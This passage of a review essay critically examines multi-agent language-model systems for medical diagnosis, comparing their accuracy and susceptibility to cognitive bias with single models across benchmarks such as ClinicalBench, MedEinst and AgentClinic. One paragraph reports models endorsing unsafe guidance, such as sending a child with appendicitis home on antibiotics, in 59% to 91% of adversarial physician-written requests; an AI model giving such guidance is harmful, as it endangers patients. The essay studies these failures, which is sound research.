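2. Each activated specialist reads the record and proposes entries, such as putting "chest pain for 2 hours" in the history of the present illness. It also suggests questions for the patient. It does not see the other specialists' proposals.
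3. The aggregator merges the proposals into the record and asks the patient the next question in plain language.

Once the findings are complete, Aegle locks them and begins the second stage. Each specialist uses them to write a diagnosis, the reasons for it and a plan, again in isolation. The aggregator then resolves the specialists' differences and writes the final note.

Aegle bars its agents from writing a diagnosis in the record before the findings are complete, but the ban doesn't restrict what they ask. A cardiology agent that already suspects heart failure can still limit its questions to the heart. Aegle's instructions even encourage this, since they direct each specialist to the information relevant to its own field.

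The orchestrator also chooses the specialists based on the patient's replies so far, so an early interpretation of the case affects who is on the team, as it does in MedAgents.

A complete record can also lack the decisive fact. Aegle's instructions for past medical history list earlier diseases, operations, injuries, allergies, and personal and family history, but not current medicines. Under the history of the present illness, they mention treatment only for the current problem. An interview could therefore fill all five fields without anyone mentioning infliximab. A separate line for medicines would be an easy improvement.

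Aegle also uses few specialists. It activated an average of 2.4 per case and 1.4 per round, while in the same test MedAgents averaged 5.0 per round and MDAgents 3.7. Chen and colleagues present the smaller number as efficiency. But an average of 1.4 means that at least 29% of the rounds had one specialist or none, and in those rounds there was no other specialist to be isolated from. Aegle's improved results are therefore unlikely to come from a large panel of independent experts.

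### Aegle's accuracy on ClinicalBench

ClinicalBench contains 1,500 anonymised records from leading Chinese hospitals, covering 24 departments and 150 diseases. The original test supplies the record, but Chen and colleagues made each system interview a simulated patient first. They ran every system in the table on DeepSeek-V3.2. Tree-of-thoughts prompting has a model explore several lines of reasoning and choose among them. The IDEA reasoning score rates how well a note connects the history, examination, diagnosis and plan, and higher is better.

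| System | Correct diagnosis | Reasoning score of the notes | Average turns in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegle | 46.93% | 72.78 | 10.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 39.60% | 64.72 | 6.4 |
| MedAgents | 39.20% | 59.85 | 7.0 |
| Tree-of-thoughts | 38.00% | 66.53 | 7.4 |
| MDAgents | 25.73% | 68.41 | 6.6 |
| Plain DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.60% | 50.51 | 20.5 |

Aegle scored 7.3 points higher than chain-of-thought, well outside the margin of error of about 2.5 points for 1,500 cases. The plain model did badly even though it held the longest interviews. Asking it to reason step by step added 14 points, so a single model with a better prompt can close a large part of the 21-point gap between Aegle and the plain model.

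MedAgents did no better than chain-of-thought, and MDAgents was only two cases ahead of the plain model. The two teams ranked in the opposite order in the MDAgents developers' own tests. Both were designed for complete questions, and Chen and colleagues had to adapt them to interviewing, so a poor fit could explain some of the weakness. This table does not show that the two systems fail on cases that arrive complete.

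Aegle had several advantages over chain-of-thought besides its specialists. Its interviews were almost four turns longer, so it may have collected more findings. It also used more computation. If each role takes one model call per round, Aegle makes about 35 calls during an interview, while chain-of-thought makes six or seven. The extra computation can't fully explain Aegle's higher score, because MedAgents consulted about five experts in each of its seven rounds and scored 7.7 points lower.

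Chen and colleagues did not test self-consistency or a single agent that fills in the same record, locks it and then diagnoses. The single-agent test would be the most informative comparison, because it would separate the benefit of an orderly record from the benefit of specialists. If the single agent also reached 47%, the record and the two stages would explain Aegle's lead.

### What the Aegle ablation measured

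Chen and colleagues removed four components from Aegle in turn: the structured record, the questions generated for each patient, the choice of specialists during the interview, and the isolation of the specialists from one another. Removing the record lowered the scores most. Replacing the generated questions with a fixed list from a physical examination textbook made interviews much longer and weakened the reasoning in the notes. Removing the isolation caused a moderate loss, which they interpret as less variety in the hypotheses and a higher risk of converging too early.

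All of these scores rate the quality of the written note, not diagnostic accuracy, and the table above suggests that the two can differ widely. MDAgents had the second-best reasoning score but got a quarter of the diagnoses right, while MedAgents had a much lower reasoning score and got 39% right. A component that improves the notes may therefore do little for the diagnosis.

The scoring method also partly explains the result for the structured record. One of the measures that fell sharply without the record was the SOAP score, which rewards notes for following the SOAP layout, so a system that no longer keeps its information in that layout will lose points.

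GPT-4o mini rated the notes. Chen and colleagues compared its ratings with those of licensed physicians on 150 notes from each of two data sets and found good agreement on reasoning, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.84. Agreement on readability was weaker, at 0.66 and 0.63. But the physicians rated notes by three single models and none by Aegle or any other team, so the check doesn't cover the systems that the ablation compared.

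The second data set consists of 322 patients with abdominal pain at one hospital. Aegle again had the best reasoning score, 71.5 against 67.6 for tree-of-thoughts, and the two tied on the SOAP score. None of these experiments measured anchoring, so the claim that Aegle reduces it is an inference from its design.

### Teams that share a conversation

Other teams of models share a running conversation but no structured record. One is Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), which Xi Chen and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Four doctor agents discuss a case, and a supervisor coordinates them and decides the final answer. Each doctor reads all the earlier messages, so only the first to speak can form an opinion without seeing another doctor's.

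The MAC study covered 302 cases of rare disease. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, MAC's top diagnosis was correct in 34.1% of cases when it had only the information from a first consultation, compared with 19.7% for GPT-4 alone. With complete information, MAC reached 53.9% and GPT-4 37.9%. Self-consistency reached 32.5% at the first consultation, so MAC's lead over it was about five cases. MAC also processed more than 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per case, compared with 118 for a plain prompt. Most of its advantage over GPT-4 could have come from repeated sampling, which self-consistency also uses.

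Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, tested the same kind of conversation without specialist roles. All three doctor agents received the same general instructions, and only the models behind them varied. The tests used 165 difficult published cases from DiagnosisArena and 498 rare-disease cases from RareBench.

| Model | DiagnosisArena, first choice correct: alone | As a team of three | RareBench, correct diagnosis in top ten: alone | As a team of three |
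|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.1% | 35.8% | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 33.9% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4% | 32.7% | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| One of each | | 36.4% | | 61.4% |

On RareBench, three copies of Gemini did worse than one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that copies of the same model reinforce each other's mistakes and abandon correct initial diagnoses. The mixed team did best on both RareBench and DiagnosisArena, but it beat the o4-mini team by only one case on DiagnosisArena.

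The large gains for Gemini and Claude on DiagnosisArena may have come from the supervisor's own judgment rather than from discussion. o4-mini supervised every team and scored 32.1% alone, which is roughly the level the two teams reached. A smaller test on 40 rare-disease cases supports this explanation. Yuan and colleagues replaced the supervisor with Gemini, which scored 30.0% alone. All three same-model teams then scored 32.5%, including the o4-mini team, which had scored 15.0% under its original supervisor. The figures are rough because there were so few cases, but they fit the simulated surgery department in which the chair's prompt mattered more than the discussion.

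### A panel with a challenger

In MAI-DxO, one model plays five doctors who have different jobs in the reasoning rather than different medical specialties. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for signs of anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist checks for errors. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

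This design targets premature closure more directly than a list of specialties does, and it is closer to the remedy Martínez and Martínez recommend for confirmation bias.

Nori and colleagues tested the panel on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each starting with two or three sentences about the patient. The o3 model alone solved 78.6%, and the panel, also running on o3, solved 81.9%. The difference was ten cases and was not statistically significant. The panel did reduce the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Accuracy gains were larger with weaker models and averaged 11 percentage points across all models. But the single models received only a minimal prompt, with no instruction to list alternatives or look for contrary evidence, so a better prompt might have closed some of the gap.

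Nori and colleagues read a number of cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that o3 seemed to anchor on first impressions, while the panel often sought contrary evidence and changed course. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The o3 model investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

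The example is weaker evidence for the challenger than it appears. Nori and colleagues report that Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison in the first round. They chose only cases of disagreement, and they don't report how many cases they read or how they recognised anchoring. They compared five versions of MAI-DxO, but none removes only the challenger, so its contribution is unknown.

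### Sharing a record against working apart

Some of these studies compared versions of one system that differed in what the agents shared, so they provide better evidence on the two halves of the designers' argument. Sanghvi and colleagues tested a shared summary in MeDxAgent, a system that interviews the patient. In one version, an extra agent summarizes the conversation before another agent makes the diagnosis. A summary written as an ordinary paragraph raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.9%, and one divided into separate fields, much like a SOAP note, raised it to 54.6%. Organizing the findings seems to help, but dividing them into fields did not improve on a paragraph.

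Sanghvi and colleagues also tried ten agents, nine specialists and a generalist, that each read the same conversation and proposed three diagnoses. A selector weighed the proposals by their relevance to the case and was told not to count votes. Accuracy fell from 52.8% to 51.1%. The system stops asking questions once its confidence reaches 95%, and the selector's confidence rose when several agents proposed the same disease, so interviews ended after an average of 15.3 questions instead of 16.0. This false consensus, in which agreement came from a shared source and not from separate checks of the evidence, led to something very like premature closure.

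An agent meant to find gaps in the evidence also lowered accuracy, to 50.6%. It obtained more answers from the patient, but Sanghvi and colleagues found that its questions tended to confirm the leading diagnosis. When that diagnosis was wrong, the system therefore collected more detail about the wrong disease.

In combination, these agents did better. The full system has the summary, the ten doctors, the gap-finder and a fourth agent that looks up diseases in a database of medical knowledge, and it reached 57.4%. Removing any one of them lowered the score:

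| Version of MeDxAgent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without any of the four | 52.8% |
| Full system | 57.4% |
| Full system without the summary | 54.4% |
| Full system without the gap-finder | 55.5% |
| Full system without the ten doctors | 55.7% |
| Full system without the database | 56.0% |

Sanghvi and colleagues explain that the summary gives the other agents better material, and that the wider range of candidates keeps the gap-finder from focusing on a single hypothesis. The full system also asked more questions, 19.2 on average, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because making a simpler version use all 20 left its accuracy at 52.8%. Testing one added component at a time would have led researchers to drop the specialists, so some of the poor results for role prompts could be due to the systems around them. The benefit was smaller with other models, 3.0 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and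 2.3 with Grok 4.1. With both, the full system scored more than five points below the basic interviewer on published case reports. Sanghvi and colleagues did not test nine more generalists in place of the nine specialists, so the 1.7 points the group contributed may have nothing to do with specialties.

In MeDxAgent, the doctors reason separately about evidence that one questioner collected. STAGE-Med, released in November 2026, goes further and lets one agent collect its own evidence. In a council of three agents, one asks about the patient's history, one orders laboratory tests and one orders scans. They share a record of the questions already asked, the results and the five leading diagnoses. A fourth agent, the global agent, can request any type of evidence, keeps its own record and never sees the council's. Each agent may take six steps.

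The two sides then each submit five ranked diagnoses, and a formula combines the lists. For each diagnosis,

score = 1 / (60 + rank on the council's list) + 1 / (60 + rank on the global agent's list)

and a list that omits the diagnosis contributes nothing. Suppose that the council never considers tuberculosis and the global agent ranks it first. Its score is 1/61, or 0.016. Heart failure in last place on both lists gets 2/65, or 0.031, so a diagnosis on both lists always ranks above one that appears on a single list. But tuberculosis still beats every other diagnosis that only one side proposed, except possibly the council's own first choice, and it will nearly always be among the final five. The formula thus protects a minority view without anyone having to recognise that it is correct.

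Li and colleagues tested this on 500 hospital cases, with all agents running on Qwen2.5-72B. A case counted as solved if one of the five diagnoses matched the hospital's main diagnosis. The score below averages the results for a strict match to the disease category and a looser match to a broader group of diseases.

| Version | Score | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only, no questions | 31.4% | 318 |
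| Global agent alone | 34.5% | not reported |
| Three unrestricted agents | 35.5% | 36,895 |
| Four unrestricted agents | 38.3% | 49,193 |
| Council alone | 38.4% | not reported |
| Council and global agent | 43.6% | 26,583 |
| MAC | 36.2% | 62,163 |
| MedAgents | 30.2% | 21,962 |

The council scored 2.9 points more than three agents without assigned types of evidence, a difference too small to be sure of with 500 cases. Adding the global agent gained another 5.2 points, just outside the margin of error. A fourth unrestricted agent gained only 2.8 points over three, so the second record seems to have helped more than another agent of the same kind. MedAgents did slightly worse than a model that saw only the main complaint. Li and colleagues describe a patient with pancreatitis for whom their adapted MedAgents recruited a liver specialist after a scan showed something near the liver, while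 MAC pursued bleeding in the gut after an abnormal blood count. Both teams kept to these early interpretations.

The scoring can still give full credit to a system that anchors, though. If STAGE-Med listed heart failure first and tuberculosis third, it would lose no points, but a doctor who followed the list from the top would begin by treating the wrong disease. Li and colleagues also did not fuse the lists of two councils, or of two global agents, which would show whether the gain depends on combining two different ways of working.

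In the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, several panels each interview the patient and order tests separately, and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses. This version solved 85.5% of cases, compared with 81.9% for a single panel. The difference was 11 cases, which could be due to chance. The multi-panel version's lead over o3 alone was statistically significant.

These results suggest that having specialists reason separately about the same findings adds little, while having them collect findings separately may add more. That would fit the conflict in the designers' argument, which expects different views from identical evidence. Aegle's specialists reason separately but all work from one interview. Separate workups would mean that a patient answers many of the same questions twice and has more tests. In MAI-DxO, the average cost of tests rose from $4,735 with one panel to $7,184 with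 several.

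## Direct tests of bias

The interview tests mostly compared the systems' accuracy without adding misleading cues. Much of the research that does add such cues tests single models. It is still relevant to teams because it shows how much bias a better model or prompt can remove without a second agent.

### Models that act out a bias

The usual method comes from BiasMedQA, a 2024 benchmark that puts a sentence inviting a bias before an exam question, such as a reminder that a recent patient with similar symptoms had a particular disease. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such sentences lowered language models' accuracy by up to 26%, and GPT-4's by up to 10.2%.

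AgentClinic tests the effect of bias in a simulated interview, where a doctor agent has 20 turns to question a patient agent and order tests before it names a diagnosis. Four agents take part, but three only run the simulation, so the benchmark tests one model at a time. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote a bias into the instructions of either the doctor agent or the patient agent. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy fell from 52% to 50.3% when the doctor agent had a cognitive bias and to 48% when the patient agent had one. With Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker open model, accuracy fell from 37% to 29% with a biased doctor and to 35% with a biased patient.

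With about 215 cases, the margin of error on such differences is nearly seven points. GPT-4's losses are well within that margin, and Mixtral's eight-point loss is only just outside it.

GPT-4 also sometimes refused to play the part, objecting to the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues in the gender bias test. These refusals can look like resistance to bias in the scores, but the model only declined an instruction to reason badly, which the doctors who anchored on "heart failure" were not given.

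### Patients who push a diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used a cue that is harder to reject. They turned 1,273 MedQA questions into conversations in which GPT-4o mini played the patient. Six models each talked to the patient for three rounds and then chose one of the four answer options. In the neutral version, the patient gave a balanced account. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong options was correct, emphasized the facts that supported it and played down the rest, though the contrary facts were still available.

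Every model lost accuracy, by 7.0 to 39.0 percentage points. GPT-3.5 fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing. Between 47% and 81% of the models' wrong answers matched the patient's belief, compared with the 33% that Zuo and colleagues would expect by chance. That 33% is probably too low, because they had the patient believe the most plausible wrong option, which some models would have picked anyway. This problem doesn't affect the measured drop in accuracy.

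They then tried three prompts on the biased conversations. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A warning about patients' biases had mixed effects. The third prompt told the model to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions before deciding, which is close to what designers expect a structured record to do. It raised the accuracy of two models by 2.0 and 2.5 points and lowered that of the other four by 2.5 to 7.0. Separating findings from opinions apparently helps little if the model doing it is already biased toward the patient's opinion.

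Another remedy was to split the work between two models. One of the six interviewed the patient, and o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, read the transcript and chose the answer. The table shows how many points each arrangement lost when the patient was biased.

| Interviewer | Drop when the interviewer also diagnoses | Drop when o1-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.0 | 14.8 |
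| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| o1-mini | 2.1 | |

The split reduced the accuracy drop caused by the biased patient for five of the six interviewers and increased it for GPT-4o. Zuo and colleagues describe the benefit in stronger terms. For instance, they calculate that the split recovered 138.6% of the accuracy that Gemini 1.5 Pro had lost. But o1-mini diagnoses more accurately, and it also raised Gemini's score with the neutral patient, from 72.8% to 81.0%. Most of the "recovery" therefore comes from better diagnosis with either patient, and the effect of the biased patient shrank only from 7.0 points to 5.5.

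o1-mini on its own did best with the biased patient, scoring 85.1%. The pairs scored between 63.7% and 75.5%. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the weaker interviewers reinforced the patient's story and left it in the transcript for o1-mini to read. A team with a shared record runs the same risk. The simulated patients were unusually stubborn, as the researchers acknowledge, so real patients would probably mislead the models less.

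### The wording and order of the evidence

The way a patient talks can mislead a model even when the patient doesn't suggest a diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retells each of 1,000 MedQA cases in clinical language and in voices that reflect a patient's social circumstances or culture. The medical facts stay the same, so the loss of accuracy between versions is a direct measure of bias. In one case, eight of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease, a form of dementia, from the clinical version, but eight of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia from the cultural version. Larger models were more accurate overall but no less prone to this effect.

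The order of information also affects when models answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) presented each case in stages and varied when the laboratory results appeared. Models tended to answer as soon as they saw those results, even when told to wait. They answered immediately 75.0% of the time when the results came early, compared with 13.9% when they came in the middle and 8.3% when they came late.

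Models that gather their own evidence seem especially sensitive to what they see first. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), swapping the order of two documents in the search results, one supporting the right answer and one a wrong answer, moved the choices of nine models by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, nine of ten showed no detectable effect. The models also read different amounts in the two conditions, so document order may not explain the whole contrast. The contrast still fits the results from interviews, where an early hypothesis affects which questions a system asks.

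### Answering too early

Premature closure needs a different test, one that checks whether a model will hold back from answering. Handler and colleagues found that leading models often chose a wrong option after the correct one was removed. They also tested a prompt that told the model to decline unless it was highly confident that an option was correct. The average rate of wrong choices on the altered MedQA questions fell from about 70% to 48%. For four of the five models, accuracy on unaltered questions dropped by only about one point. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also lost accuracy on the unaltered questions.

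One extra rule therefore removed about a third of the error without a second agent. A team should have to beat that result, because comparing it with a model that lacks the rule would overstate the team's benefit.

When physicians judged that a question lacked necessary context but showed no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73% to 96% of cases. But when a question suggested an emergency, they failed to urge the patient to seek care in only 5% to 36% of cases. The case of the woman with tuberculosis, who had a cough and two months of worsening breathlessness, was probably between these two in urgency.

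Handler and colleagues also used 191 physician-written requests designed to draw out unsafe answers. One describes a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asks for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with and without the safety rule, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis. Across all 191 requests, the models committed to unsafe guidance 59% to 91% of the time, and the safety rule lowered each model's rate by 9 to 20 percentage points.

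*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes an error that came from the model's own reading of a case. The patient's medicines included co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic, and valaciclovir, an antiviral. The model correctly concluded that the patient's immune system was weak, but it assumed that HIV was the cause. It settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer linked to HIV, and missed a lymphoma that had come back. Patients also take both drugs after chemotherapy or a transplant, which a cancer specialist would probably have considered. A team is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it could do so only if another agent rechecked the medicines and questioned the assumption of HIV.

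### A devil's advocate and a senior doctor

The main experiment in favour of teams, by Ke and colleagues, tested three teams of GPT-4 Turbo agents on their 16 cases in which bias had misled the original doctors. In every team, one junior resident proposes a diagnosis, a second argues against it as devil's advocate, and a recorder summarises the discussion. The second team also has an expert in whatever specialty the case requires. The third instead has a senior doctor, whose job is to point out cognitive biases in the first diagnosis and keep the residents from settling on a diagnosis too early.

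After the discussion, the first resident gives the most likely diagnosis and one alternative, and the answer counts as correct if either is right. Each team worked through every case five times. Three doctors with at least five years' experience also read the cases, each giving a leading diagnosis and two alternatives.

| Group | First diagnosis correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Residents and recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
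| The same, with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| The same, with a senior doctor who looks for bias | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Three doctors working alone | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

The rise in accuracy from 0% to 76% may overstate how much bias the team corrected. Ke and colleagues gave the first resident a personality that makes swift assumptions, so the 0% is partly a product of the prompt. They did not report how GPT-4 Turbo would have done with a neutral instruction. If it would have been right half the time, much of the team's improvement came from undoing errors that the prompt had caused.

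Starting from zero also hides any harm that the discussion might do. Suppose that a first diagnosis is right with probability a, and that discussion repairs a share r of the wrong diagnoses and spoils a share s of the right ones. Then

change in accuracy = r × (1 − a) − s × a

Every initial diagnosis in Ke and colleagues' experiment was wrong (a = 0), so the devil's advocate could only help, and the experiment gives no estimate of s, the share of right diagnoses that a team spoils. The smallest team corrected 64% of its wrong diagnoses. Mull and colleagues put the rate of diagnostic error in practice at 10% to 20%. If the team also corrected 64% of those errors, it would still spoil more diagnoses than it corrected if s exceeded 7% (at an error rate of 10%) or 16% (at 20%).

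A second missing comparison is with a single model that reconsiders its diagnosis. GPT-4 Turbo could have been shown its own first diagnosis and asked to look for findings that don't fit and to name two possibilities. This would have given it the second look and extra guess that the teams had. Without this comparison, the benefit of using several agents can't be separated from the benefit of reconsidering.

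The cases have no versions without the misleading element, so nobody can calculate how much the bias reduced the team's accuracy, or whether it reduced a single model's accuracy more.

### Which role helped

Adding the specialist produced four more correct runs out of 80, while adding the senior doctor produced ten more. The role closest to the MedAgents and MDAgents design therefore helped least. The senior doctor was explicitly instructed to look for bias, much like Dr. Challenger in MAI-DxO. Following that instruction requires no medical specialty, and a single model could do it too.

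Either gain could be due to chance, though. Ke and colleagues tested each team against the doctors but not against the other teams. Even if all 80 runs were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two teams would be about 14 points, which is more than the largest observed difference of 12.5 points.

The repeated runs of each case were far from independent. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), gives results for each case from the team with the senior doctor. That team solved 12 of the 16 cases in all five runs, one case in four runs and three cases in none. Repeating a case added almost no information, so the experiment has closer to 16 observations per team than 80. A gain of ten runs amounts to two cases. The same problem weakens the comparison with the doctors, because the significance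 test counted every run separately.

The earlier version also reports how often the most likely diagnosis alone was right. The stated total is 57 of 80 runs, or 71%, but the results for the individual cases add up to 52, or 65%. Both figures are far above the 27% for the doctors' first choices, so the advantage over the doctors doesn't depend on the extra guess. However, the doctors had no colleague to argue with and no second round.

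The woman with tuberculosis was one of the three cases that the team never solved. The description stopped before her infliximab use came to light, so the agents presumably did not have this information.

GPT-4 Turbo may also have seen some of the cases in training, which would have given the team an unfair advantage. Its training text went up to April 2023, and 15 of the 16 cases came from published reports, many of them older than that. Those reports give the right diagnosis and discuss the bias that delayed it. Ke and colleagues added one unpublished case as a check, and the team solved it every time, which is reassuring, though it is only one case.

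In a letter the journal published in January 2025, *Advantages and Inconveniences of a Multi-Agent Large Language Model System*, Bousquet and Beltramin (2025) called the study's margin over the doctors surprising and pointed out that the doctors' low score had left a lot of room for improvement. They asked for a comparison with a single model, particularly one using tree-of-thoughts prompting. They also asked how much text the agents produced, because of the cost and because doctors who receive too much advice tend to ignore it, as they did with automatic prescription warnings. According to the journal's note beneath the letter, the corresponding author of the original study declined to respond.

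### Pairs of cases with different answers

The strongest evidence against teams comes from MedEinst, a benchmark released in January 2026 by Chen and colleagues (separate from the Aegle paper). It is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution after the problem has changed. The benchmark contains 5,383 pairs of cases made from DDXPlus patients, each consisting of an ordinary case and a version altered by a language model.

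One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man with sudden, stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast pulse and low oxygen, whose relative has had a collapsed lung. In the ordinary case the man has had one too, and a collapsed lung is the right diagnosis. In the altered case he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, and the right diagnosis is a clot in the lung. A model that answers "collapsed lung" both times shows the bias being tested.

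For every 1,000 pairs, the open model Qwen3-32B solved about 402 ordinary cases. On the altered versions of those cases, it gave the new correct diagnosis 119 times, repeated the old one 175 times, and named a third disease 108 times. Its bias trap rate is 175 divided by 402, or about 43.5%.

Chen and colleagues ran MDAgents on the same Qwen3-32B, so the underlying model is not a confounder. They also ran DyLAN, the team method without particular roles, and their own system, ECR-Agent.

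| System | Ordinary case correct | Both cases correct | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40.25% | 11.86% | 43.46% |
| MDAgents | 29.70% | 10.34% | 40.34% |
| DyLAN | 32.11% | 8.11% | 41.69% |
| ECR-Agent without training cases | 55.49% | 19.94% | 38.32% |
| ECR-Agent | 69.49% | 24.21% | 33.75% |
| GPT-5 alone | 54.30% | 15.78% | 51.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 53.58% | 10.97% | 60.90% |

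MDAgents lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary cases by more than ten points, a drop too large to be due to chance with over 5,000 cases. Chen and colleagues also conclude that team discussion amplifies bias because the agents reinforce one another's first guess, but their figures for MDAgents don't support this. The trap rate fell slightly, by 3.1 points, and MDAgents solved the altered version of 35% of the ordinary cases it got right, compared with 29% for the model alone.

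Even the small improvement is doubtful. The margin of error on the difference in trap rates is about 3.2 points, as large as the difference. The two rates also cover different cases, because each system's rate includes only the pairs whose ordinary case it solved. MDAgents solved fewer ordinary cases, and those may have had the clearest findings, which would make their altered versions easier too. Comparing the systems on the pairs whose ordinary case both solved would settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

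A low trap rate means little if a system solves few ordinary cases. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a lower trap rate (36.74%) than MDAgents, but it solved only 14.93% of ordinary cases.

DyLAN's trap rate was within about a point of MDAgents', so the specialist roles had no visible effect on susceptibility, although the two teams' discussion procedures also differ. MDAgents' accuracy was poor even though it used more computation than the lone model.

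MedEinst gives a system each case whole and on its own, with no earlier label and nobody pushing a diagnosis, so it doesn't measure anchoring on an early cue. A system fails the altered case when it misses a decisive finding or gives it too little weight, perhaps because the rest of the case fits a familiar pattern. It could also fail through lack of knowledge, for example if it didn't know how strongly an old vein clot points to a new one in the lung. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the original data made the two diseases almost equally likely, which helps to explain why even GPT-5 solved barely half of the ordinary cases. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1%, but the benchmark has no score for doctors attempting the cases themselves.

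Whether more knowledge goes with less bias depends on the test. Al Essa and colleagues argue from their experiment with students that lack of knowledge is one reason people are susceptible to bias. The results with stubborn patients fit this view, since the more accurate models lost fewer points. In MedEinst, however, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate single models and among the easiest to trap. Chen and colleagues think that stronger models have learned typical patterns so well that they overlook exceptions. If so, a team built on a stronger model would start with more of this bias to correct.

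Chen and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because they propose ECR-Agent as a replacement for teams that debate. ECR-Agent produces a first impression and, separately, a list of findings marked as present, absent or not mentioned. It then searches the medical literature and weighs the evidence for and against each candidate disease. The full version also learned from 853 training cases drawn from the same source as the test, with GPT-5 correcting its reasoning when it was wrong. MDAgents and DyLAN had no such preparation.

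The version of ECR-Agent without training cases is the fairer comparison with the single model, and it still beat that model by 15 points on accuracy and five on trap rate. Some of that gain may come from the literature search. The rest would support one part of the designers' argument, that keeping findings separate from hypotheses protects against bias, but ECR-Agent does this without a panel of specialists.

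### Misleading advice to a team

A human doctor may also mislead a team of agents. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with GPT-4.1 in every role. A doctor agent interviews a patient agent for ten turns, can order tests, and may then consult a specialist agent for up to five turns. Another agent plays a human adviser who makes a suggestion, such as a specialty and a type of disease to consider. Liu and colleagues inserted the suggestion at the point where the doctor agent's working diagnosis had changed most in a run without advice. These changes clustered in the second and third turns of the interview and at the start of the specialist consultation.

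On 50 MedQA cases, the team answered 50% correctly without suggestions. Correct suggestions raised this to 56%, or 60% when they came with reasons. Wrong suggestions lowered it to 48%, a loss of one case. Liu and colleagues also wrote wrong suggestions in the style of nine cognitive biases. Accuracy then ranged from 44% for overconfidence to 52% for judging by resemblance to a typical case, with 50% for anchoring. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about 14 points, so these results can't establish whether the team was misled or robust.

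The doctor agent did respond to the advice in other ways. After wrong suggestions, it ordered more tests and disagreed more with the specialist. In one conversation, the adviser proposed a viral brain infection. The doctor agent took the idea seriously but returned to a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug, because the patient was rigid and sweating and had taken haloperidol for a long time. Correct suggestions made the doctor agent more likely to settle early, sometimes without consulting the specialist at all. An adviser that is usually right could therefore encourage premature closure, which would cause trouble when the adviser is wrong.

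Larger losses appeared in a subset of 25 cases in which the diagnosis had shifted sharply during both the interview and the consultation. Without advice, the team solved 60% of them. A wrong suggestion during the interview cut this to 32%. That drop of 28 points, or seven cases, is larger than the margin of error of about 19 points. A wrong suggestion during the consultation cut it to between 40% and 48%, a drop that could be a real effect or chance. Some of the paper's other comparisons are unreliable. One table gives a baseline of 19.0% for 25 cases, which is impossible with 25 cases but would match four correct out of 21.

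Liu and colleagues measured how much the misleading advice lowered accuracy by comparing the same cases with and without it, but they tested only the team. Giving the same advice to a lone doctor agent with no specialist to consult would show whether consultation reduced the effect. The 32% result gives one hint, since the team solved barely half as many cases as it had without the advice, even though the specialist was still available after the advice was given in the interview.

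## Comparisons with single models by other groups

Several other groups have compared the accuracy of teams and single models on the same questions. Their results favour teams much less than the developers' own.

### Four kinds of medical task

In *MedAgentBoard*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, testing teams against single models and against conventional methods, meaning smaller programs trained for one particular task. Some of them had also built ColaCare, one of the teams tested, so they had no obvious motive to make teams look bad.

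The first task was answering questions about text and images, with 200 questions from each dataset. DeepSeek-V3 was the single model and also every agent in each team, except in ReConcile, which mixes three different models. A second model, Qwen-VL-Max, interpreted the images.

| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | Pathology images | Radiology images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
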